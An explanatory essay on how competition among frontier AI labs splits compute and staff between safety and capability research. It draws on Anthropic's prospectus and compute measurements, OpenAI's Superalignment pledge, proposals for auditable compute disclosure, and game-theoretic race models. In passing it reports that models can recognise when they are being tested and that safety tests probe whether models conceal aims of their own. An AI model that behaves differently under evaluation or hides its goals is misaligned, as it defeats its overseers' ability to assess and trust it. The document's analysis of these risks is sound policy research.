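# How competition among AI labs divides effort between safety and capability research

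## What a lab divides between safety and capability research

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. *Capability research* at these labs makes models able to do more, and it includes training stronger ones. *Safety research* makes models less likely to cause harm, whether because people misuse them, they make mistakes, or they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The labs also serve paying customers. All three activities use the same chips and, to a large extent, the same people, so a lab that puts more into one has less left for the others.

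A lab that moves chips from capability research to safety research gets its next model later. How much the delay hurts the lab depends on whether its rivals slow down too, and their choices depend on what they expect the first lab to do. Most of the theory on the subject is about which choices labs settle on when each is responding to what it expects of the others.

### What there is to divide

The largest item is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates three uses of it. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research trains new models and tests better methods, and safety research takes the rest. Write *i*, *x* and *s* for the fractions of compute that go to customers,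 capability research and safety research. Then

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1,

and any increase in *s* has to come out of *i* or *x*. The fraction *x* is the lab's research share and *s* its safety share.

These are shares of a growing amount of compute. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps its safety share at 5 percent has twice as much safety compute after half a year. It could truthfully announce the doubling without having changed its priorities.

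Evidence from Anthropic mostly suggests that the three uses do compete for compute. In the prospectus (the "S-1") that it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, the company called its compute "a single, fungible pool", as Gan notes. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic ran training on some of Amazon's chips in the evening and paused it by day, when customer traffic rose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic told investors that demand exceeds the compute it has, but not how it decides the split. The uses would compete less if a lab had some chips that were good only for training and others that were good only for inference, because cutting research might then free nothing for customers. Anthropic did warn that it could end up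 with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. It also buys most of its compute years ahead, so the total is more or less fixed in the short run.

Extra safety compute can therefore come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's comparison, taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged but reduces the service customers get. Taking it from capability research preserves their service for now but delays better models, which also gives safety researchers more time to learn something before each new model appears. Gan's scenario borrows its main risk and timing figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of any real lab. In it, research speed rises only with the square root of compute and the stock of chips keeps growing, so halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens 18 months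 of development to only about 22. A lab with no competitors might accept a four-month delay, but a lab whose nearest rival is three months behind would lose its lead.

Skilled staff are harder to count. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figure cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caution that compute is an imperfect gauge of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. People can't switch between safety and capability research every evening the way a chip cluster switches between training and inference. But the distinction between staff and compute is weakening. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time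 in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Because those agents run on chips, a lab that once had to hire more researchers to expand its safety or capability work can now do so partly by assigning more compute.

A lab also decides how long to wait between training a model and releasing it, or between one model and the next. Much safety work can happen only in that interval, because it involves examining the model about to be released. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

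*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the simplest form of the argument that safety research needs time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work.) If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and know less by the time any given level of capability arrives. The paper also gives its opponents' reply that safety researchers need strong models to study and may soon use them as colleagues, so slowing the development of frontier models slows safety research as well. If so, delay is less valuable, but a month spent with a given model is still worth something. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and accrues as the months pass, and much depends on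 that assumption.

### Two labs that both end up fast

Two labs, A and B, each choose one of two policies. A careful lab takes the time it needs to test its models and funds the research this requires. A fast lab puts everything it can into being first. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who had rival states in mind more than rival companies. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

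| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both labs go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. "Both fast" is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. A lab that switched to careful by itself would drop from 2 to 0. "Both careful" is not an equilibrium, because either lab could go from 3 to 4 by switching to fast. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither lab is stupid or malicious, and telling lab A that both labs would be better off careful doesn't help, because A already knows that.

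Lab heads sometimes talk as if they were in this position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both urged a slower pace of development, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Yet on thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A lab in A's place would say this, but so would a lab that had no wish to slow down and wanted credit for being willing, so the statements don't settle which game the labs are playing.

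The outcome depends on the payoffs, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. They think racing is more dangerous than its advocates allow, so they lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. This doesn't change the incentives, because 1 is still more than the 0 a player gets by staying careful while its rival races. They also argue that a lead may be worth less than it seems, since competitors can, for instance, steal a model or train their own on its answers. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A player facing a careful rival then gains nothing by racing, so "both careful" becomes an equilibrium alongside "both fast".

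They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is borderline on their exact numbers, since racing still does at least as well as being careful whatever the rival does. If the lone racer's payoff were slightly below 3, each lab would do best by matching its rival, so its choice would depend on what it expected the rival to do. Whether labs face a dilemma or a problem of trust therefore depends on how much one lab gains by getting ahead of a careful rival.

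Real labs can choose from a range of speeds and react to one another, which a four-cell table leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at each date and may race or pause depending on how far their models have run ahead of safety.

### What the payoffs contain

Suppose the payoffs are sums of money, and A goes fast while B stays careful. A gains 1 and B loses 3. Economists use the term *business stealing* for the part of a lab's gain that is only a rival's loss. All of A's gain is business stealing here, because the two labs' combined payoff falls from 6 to 4.

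An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than whoever made the choice. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the most important one in this setting the *hazard externality*, which is the part of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. With three identical labs in Gan's model, each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the group, and none of the harm to people outside the labs.

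A *spillover* is a benefit of one lab's research that reaches others who did not fund it, as when a lab publishes a method for detecting deceptive models and its rivals adopt it. The *capture share* is the fraction of a result's total value that the lab producing it keeps. If a safety result is worth 100 to the world, including 5 to the lab, a lab that considers only its commercial return will not spend 20 to produce it, even though the world would see a net gain of 80.

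### Why the line between safety and capability blurs

Much research serves both safety and capability, and training on human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. This is safety research because it makes the first model less likely to insult its user or help with something dangerous. It also makes the model better at following instructions and staying on the subject, which people will pay for, so a lab would use the method even if it had no concern for safety.

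Other safety work brings its lab no revenue. For example, testing whether a model conceals aims of its own, or could help somebody build a weapon, gives customers no new feature. At best, the lab can release the model as planned, and at worst it must delay the release. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such tests lose much of their value when a lab cannot act on a bad result. Competition can therefore both shrink the budget for safety research and make its findings less useful.

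Test scores don't separate the two kinds of progress well either. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis, compared dozens of models' scores on standard safety tests with their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose with general capability and training compute. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had only trained a bigger model. The models studied are now more than two years old. The correlation also doesn't make the scores worthless, since a model that knows more may really make fewer harmful mistakes.

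The remedy proposed there is to define safety research as a set of goals that can be separated empirically from general progress. This is narrower than the definition at the start of this section, which counts human-feedback training even when a lab does it for the money. The wider definition covers whatever protects people, while the narrower one comes closer to the work that a lab under competitive pressure has least reason to fund.

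Each lab still has to decide which work counts as safety and which as capability. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes measurements for other labs to adopt. According to Reuters, Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and so called its safety figures (examined in the next section) conservative. A lab that counted the same projects as safety would report a higher safety share for the same work. The overlap also matters for regulation. In Gan's calculations, a regulator who fixes the shares before knowing how well safety research works loses little by doing so, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, the regulator no longer knows in advance how much must be given up for a given safety share.

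### Three decisions

Competition affects three decisions that discussions of "safety spending" tend to treat as one, and later sections take them in this order. The first is how much to spend on safety, as in the two-lab example. The second is which safety problems to work on. With the same budget, a lab can study failures that its customers notice and complain about, or failures whose prevention would mostly benefit other people. This choice depends more on the capture share than on the speed of the race. Rivals may help by picking different problems, but they may also all pick the same one, so that part of the effort adds nothing (economists call this *duplication*) while nobody works on another problem.

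Safety work may also protect some users better than others. Safeguards that work well for a professional programmer writing in English may do much less for a lonely teenager, or for someone writing in a language that none of the testers read. A lab could spend heavily on safety, choose its problems sensibly, and still leave these users poorly protected.

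## What labs disclose about their spending on safety research

Most public information about how frontier labs divide their compute comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published measurements of the share of its research compute that went to safety during a single week. The prospectus for its share sale, made public on 26 October, gives dollar figures for compute but none for safety. Combining the two allows a rough estimate of what one lab spends on compute for safety research.

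### Anthropic's compute bill

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware worked out from the prospectus roughly where the money went:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot (at most) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
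| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

Paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of the bill in 2025 and at most 27 percent in 2026. The last row shows what remains after subtracting paying and free users, which grew from about half of the total to about two thirds. It includes capability research, safety research and Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, so it is larger than the research share *x* in Gan's equation.

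Anthropic's spending on customers more than doubled while its revenue rose fourteenfold, so it earned far more from each dollar of compute than it had a year before. The prospectus doesn't show how much of the extra research compute went to safety. It lists Anthropic's three main costs as cost of revenue, research and development (R&D), and sales and marketing, with no separate line for safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that an earlier draft reviewed by Reuters had no figure for safety research either.

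### A safety share with two denominators

In its September post, Anthropic proposed that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee the AI agents doing it. The post also included Anthropic's own measurements of how much compute it used for safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for "AI-driven" R&D, which Reuters describes as research carried out by AI itself.

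The 6 percent and 12 percent figures are shares of different totals, so they can't be added together. Neither total includes the compute that serves customers. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for AI R&D that week, 6 of them on safety. If the AI-driven part took 20 units, 12 percent of it, or 2.4 units, went to safety. The other 3.6 units used for safety were 4.5 percent of the remaining 80. The AI-driven part can't have taken more than 50 units, because 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the total of 6 units used for safety.

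Large training runs may explain some of the gap. El Comercio's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* reports that Anthropic said safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. If the company doesn't count those training runs as AI-driven, they add to the first total but not the second. The 12 percent would then be closer to safety's share of day-to-day experiments, but this is a guess about how Anthropic classified the runs.

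Applying the 6 percent to the two thirds of the bill that went to training, research and internal use puts safety's share of all compute at about 4 percent, or roughly $360 million for the half-year, compared with $2.38 billion for serving customers. The estimate is crude because it assumes that a week in July resembled the six months before it, that a dollar buys the same amount of computing in every use, and that all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude was research. Still, it is close to the 5 percent assumed in Gan's scenario.

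Anthropic calls these figures conservative, but its rule for work with both purposes covers only projects that serve safety and capability equally. A project could mostly serve safety and also make models more useful, as training on human feedback often does. If Anthropic counted such projects as safety, a stricter rule would lower the share. Outsiders can't tell whether 6 percent is too low or too high without seeing how the company sorted its projects.

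Reporting has also made the figures less precise. Ghaffary reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The company had measured only research compute, and the safety work it counted includes much more than monitoring.

### What Anthropic told investors

In the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, but was much more definite that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. It also told investors that being at the frontier involves a steady run of overlapping releases. An executive who believed all this and cared only about next year's revenue would put additional computing power into capability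 research.

Chips seem to be a tighter limit than cash, at least at short notice. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi quotes, which is almost fifteen times its compute bill for the preceding six months. Much of that money is already committed, since the company has signed compute deals worth roughly $800 billion. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds it, the company buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit, according to Tom's Hardware. A lab in this position could expand safety research quickly by paying the higher price, without taking chips from anyone, as long as there are chips to rent.

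The returns on this spending are unclear partly because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic told investors that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and that some capabilities may come to light only after release, once they have caused a serious incident. Testing therefore provides less assurance per dollar than it would if models behaved the same way whether or not they were being tested.

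Anthropic warned in a public filing that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models had caused no harm, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). If so, Anthropic's safety spending partly protects its rivals, and Anthropic could still be harmed by their neglect of safety. Each lab then has some reason to leave the spending to the others.

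A prospectus's list of risks may be weak evidence of what a company actually fears, because companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. Thezvi, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. Anthropic did tell investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy systems. That is hard to reconcile with returns it calls unclear, unless it expects the reward to come late.

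Anthropic's public statements about its effort are less precise than its measurements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He counted informing the public and arguing for regulation among those efforts. Both use hardly any compute, so a 6 percent share of research compute neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

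### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date to the problem over four years. Because this amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the total grew. If the total had doubled every six months, the rate in Gan's scenario, the share would have fallen to 5 percent after one year and little more than 1 percent after two.

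OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work across the company over several years. The new wording was more generous in that it was no longer limited to the compute secured by July 2023, but it was also easier to satisfy because work on the safety of existing products could now count. OpenAI published no method of measurement with either version, so outsiders could not check whether it met the pledge.

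OpenAI does not appear to have published a measured safety share since then, and neither do Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Outsiders know even OpenAI's total costs only through the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts them at $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion. Its source is an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, but outsiders can't tell from this what OpenAI used the chips for.

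### The call for a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, makes the best-known proposal for what labs ought to spend. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. The figure reflects a judgement that safety deserved funding on a scale comparable to capability, and was not derived from a model of how much safety research is needed. At the time, only a few percent of AI papers dealt with safety.

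Since the proposal concerns budgets, which pay for staff as well as chips, Anthropic's 6 percent can't simply be set against it. A little algebra shows how far apart they could be. Let *c* be the fraction of a lab's R&D budget that pays for compute. Suppose that 6 percent of the compute goes to safety and, to be as generous as possible, that all the rest of the budget, including every researcher's salary, goes to safety too. The safety share of the budget is then

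0.06*c* + (1 − *c*),

which reaches one third only if *c* is below about 71 percent. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's R&D spending as mostly compute. If "mostly" means more than 71 percent, Anthropic could assign its entire research staff to safety and still miss the target, unless it moved chips as well.

### Counting people

Counting safety staff raises the same problem of deciding what to include, and outsiders have less information to work from. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds up estimates for individual organisations and arrives at about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. Labs rarely disclose how many employees work on each subject, so any such total includes guesses about their teams.

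Former employees sometimes give staffing figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff there focused on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He had seen the organisation from within, which gave him knowledge that outsiders lack. But his figures depended on whose work he counted as addressing those risks, and he probably would not have included someone who kept the company's chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice.

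In November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing a delay to Anthropic's next flagship model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wrote that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. A hundred people are about 2 percent of Anthropic's staff. Without the size of the teams they joined, readers can't tell whether safety staff grew by a tenth or doubled. Some of those who moved will be doing compliance or security work, which may be valuable but isn't research.

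### What a comparable disclosure would contain

Even if every lab reported its safety share for the same week, the figures would not be comparable, because each lab would classify its own projects. According to Business Today, Anthropic has acknowledged the lack of a standard method. A lab in the middle of a large training run would also report a lower safety share than one that had just finished, even if their priorities were identical.

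*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers the most detailed remedy so far. It proposes that a lab log every job it runs, including the chip-hours used, the person or agent who started it, and the data involved. The lab would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and publish the conversion rates, since the rates alone could shift the result for Anthropic, which uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The lab would then sort the jobs, estimate how much of its hardware stood idle, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks.

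In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability R&D and 19 percent to serve customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. Another 4 percent runs classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, and 4 percent goes to R&D with little effect on capability. The remaining 2 percent serves customers whose conversations the lab later uses for training, so they add it to the capability total.

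Dean and Larsen's sorting rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it counts any work that improves capability as capability research, even if the work's main purpose is safety. Under this rule, much of the human-feedback work discussed earlier would no longer count as safety research, and Anthropic's 6 percent would probably fall. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. To let readers judge it, they ask labs to describe about 30 projects picked at random from those classed as non-capability, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

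An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first publish it in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later in financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They still expect problems if labs relabel capability work as safety work or run it on someone else's chips. They say their basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

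That accuracy would be enough to verify a slowdown, which is their purpose. In their example, a lab that agrees to slow down cuts its capability share from 66 to 20 percent, a change much larger than an error of a few points. Comparing safety budgets is harder. If the 6 percent error is a share of all compute, it is larger than the entire 4 percent that the example lab spends on non-capability research, and auditors could not reliably tell a lab that spends 3 percent from one that spends 6.

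A compute log also leaves out staff time, so a lab whose safety work needs many researchers and few chips would look negligent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on whether automated research speeds up capability more than safety, but it proposes two measures that would help here: how researchers divide their time, and the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the part that pays for equipment such as chips instead of staff. The capital share is close to the *c* in the calculation above. With both figures, an outsider could put compute and salaries on one scale and work out what fraction of a lab's research budget goes to safety.

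## How a race moves resources from safety to speed

In the two-lab table, a lab could only be careful or fast. In this section's models, a lab can choose any degree of caution in between, but it still chooses only once, before the race begins. These models can still show how safety changes when more labs enter, when labs learn more about one another, and when all labs have more to spend.

### A race that rewards skipped precautions

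In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level *q*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus *q*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes, so the risk of disaster depends on its safety level alone. Its AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster.

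A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Among companies, enmity depends largely on how much of the prize goes to whoever succeeds first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for firms, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Being first may not be worth that much, and a disaster could damage the wider economy the firm depends on.

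Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. A slight cut in safety can decide the race if *m* is small, but if *m* is large, the teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions seldom changes the order of finish.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. The authors thought this close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Now let one of *n* identical teams lower its safety level by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Each extra win is worth *q* × *e*, because the AI would have worked with probability *q* whoever built it, and *e* is what the team gains by being the builder. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and the chance that such a win ends in disaster has now gone up by *d*. In equilibrium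 the gain and the loss are equal:

*q* × *e* / *m* = 1 / *n*, so *q* = *m* / (*e* × *n*),

with *q* equal to 1 whenever the formula gives more than that.

A team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. So the more teams there are, the less each has to lose by cutting corners, while the extra chance of winning from doing so stays at *d*/*m*. Enmity and the number of teams are interchangeable in this formula, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose the same safety level as two teams with an enmity of 1.

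How much this applies to real labs depends on whether there will be a single winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead may be worth less than it seems, which amounts to saying that enmity is low. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the first to reach AGI would dominate others militarily and economically. Several labs now sell similar products, which looks more like low enmity. But a lab's choices depend on what its leaders expect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the leaders seem to sincerely believe that the winner will decide humanity's future, and that this belief matters more for competition than whether they are right.

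### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', more capable teams are more cautious. A team with capability *k* chooses a safety level *q* = *k* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team always wins.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap *g* between the top two matters. Let *q* be the leader's safety level, which is also the probability that its AI works. The runner-up can win only by setting its own safety level at least *g* below the leader's, which gives it a working AI with probability at most *q* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *q* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of the benefit it loses when a rival succeeds instead. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as *q* is no more than *g*/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead cannot be safer than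 that. Two evenly matched leaders will take almost no precautions, however far ahead of the other teams they are.

Putting *e* = 1 and *m* = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 60% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 61% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own strength or anyone else's, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's strength or only their own depends on the case. When enmity and *m* are both low, it can be safer for them to know everyone's.

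Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With *m* = 8 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with four teams and 2.1 percent with two. If all capabilities are public, the chance at the same *m* is 22 percent with four teams and 12 percent with two.

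Labs today are closer to the public case than research groups were in 2013, since anyone can test a rival's released models, though not its unreleased ones. The disclosures discussed in the last section would add to what rivals know. Under this model of a race, that could be harmful if two labs learned that they were nearly tied.

The result depends on each team choosing once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by trimming safety a little at a time, each in response to the others. But their formulas don't include time, so a team can't slow down because a rival has, and it can use news about a rival only to choose its own level of risk better. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh class this model and the next one as static games, in which players decide once and for all. In their own model, where firms respond over time, hiding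 progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic's decision to delay its next flagship model came partway through the race, and teams in the 2013 model can't make that kind of choice.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects. They doubt that anyone can do much about *m*, which mostly depends on the technology, but suggest favouring technical approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

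### Splitting one pool among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas teams in the 2013 model have no budget. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes a disaster less likely once AGI arrives, but delays its arrival. In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed overall and the risk of disaster on arrival rises.

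A small example shows how this can happen. Its formulas and numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Take *n* firms with equal resources, each of which puts a fraction *v* into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI brings disaster equals the winner's own *v*, so a winner that put a fifth of its resources into speed causes a disaster one time in five. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 100. Each firm's expected payoff is then

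100 × (its chance of winning) × (1 − *v*) − 100 × (the chance that anyone causes a disaster).

Suppose all firms choose the same *v* and one of them considers raising its own by a small amount *d*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *d* × (*n* − 1) / (*n*² × *v*). Each win that it takes from a rival is worth 100 × (1 − *v*). The threat of disaster cancels out here, because the rival would have been just as likely to cause one. All of this gain is business stealing.
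- It would have won one race in *n* anyway, and such a win is now more likely to end in disaster by *d*. A disaster costs it 200 compared with a safe win, since it loses the prize of 100 and suffers the damage of 100.

The two effects balance when (*n* − 1)(1 − *v*) = 2*nv*, which gives

*v* = (*n* − 1) / (3*n* − 1).

If the industry has 100 units of resources to share, the outcome is:

| | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
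|---|---|---|---|
| Resources of each firm | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| Fraction spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Expected payoff of each firm | +20 | 0 | −9 |
| Expected payoff of a firm that drops out while its rivals carry on | −20 | −25 | −27 |

The total pool of resources is the same in every column. With two firms, a firm considering speeding up already wins half the time, so it can gain at most the other half. With four firms, its rivals win three quarters of the time, so it has more to gain. The example assumes that danger depends on how a firm splits its resources between safety and speed, not on how much it has. If small firms were also worse at safety because of their size, dividing the pool among more firms would do more harm than the table shows.

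### Racing for something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the number of firms at which the expected value of AGI to a firm turns negative the critical market size. In their example it is three. With four firms, each expects to lose 9 and would be better off without the race. Yet none of them drops out, because a firm that did would still be exposed to its rivals' disasters and would give up its own chance of the prize. Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, gives the same explanation in an article published by the school (2026). The negative value is what each firm expects before anyone knows who will win, and the winner in the example still expects to come out 45 ahead.

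The critical number depends on how much the firms themselves lose in a disaster. In the example, it is 2 plus the prize divided by each firm's loss. If the loss is a tenth of the prize, the critical number is 12. If the loss is three times the prize, even three firms are too many. The five labs named at the start of the first section would be past the critical number if each stood to lose more than a third of the prize. Executives and shareholders can lose more than their company is worth, because they would live through the disaster too, but the company itself can't. An industry may therefore look worthwhile to every company in it long after it has stopped being worthwhile for everyone else.

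*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a more extreme case, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of the equilibrium condition entirely and the fear of coming second dominates each side's decision. In the example it cancels only in part, because a firm still cares whether its own win ends in disaster. That is the only reason it spends anything on safety, so how much of the danger a lab ignores depends on whether it believes its own precautions work. The next section covers Gan's attempt to measure how much of the rush comes from the prize and how much from ignored risk.

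Bueno de Mesquita thinks his result also helps explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that applied to every firm would relieve each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a firm can want the rule for selfish reasons.

### When more resources make firms safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical market size, but raises the risk when there are more.

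The example reproduces this if the firms are impatient, meaning they care less about gains and losses that come later. When there are two firms, they expect AGI to be good for them, so they have a reason to hurry besides beating each other. If they are richer, they will reach it soon anyway, so this reason matters less and they can move resources to safety. When there are four firms, they expect AGI to be bad for them, so each has some reason to delay it. But if they are richer, it will arrive soon whatever any one of them does, so each can delay it only a little and has more reason to race.

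When resources are very scarce, firms in the example spend 25 percent on speed, however many firms there are. As resources grow, that share falls towards 20 percent if there are two firms and rises towards 27 percent if there are four. With three firms it stays at 25 percent, because AGI is worth nothing to them either way. The changes are small because of the numbers chosen, and a different formula for the danger could make them larger.

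A government that limits access to compute may therefore lower the risk in a crowded industry and raise it in a concentrated one. Dziuda recommends policies that limit the number of competitors and then give the remaining ones enough support to pursue safety along with capability. This approach has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Dziuda notes that competition often benefits consumers and spurs innovation, and a government would have to decide which firms survived.

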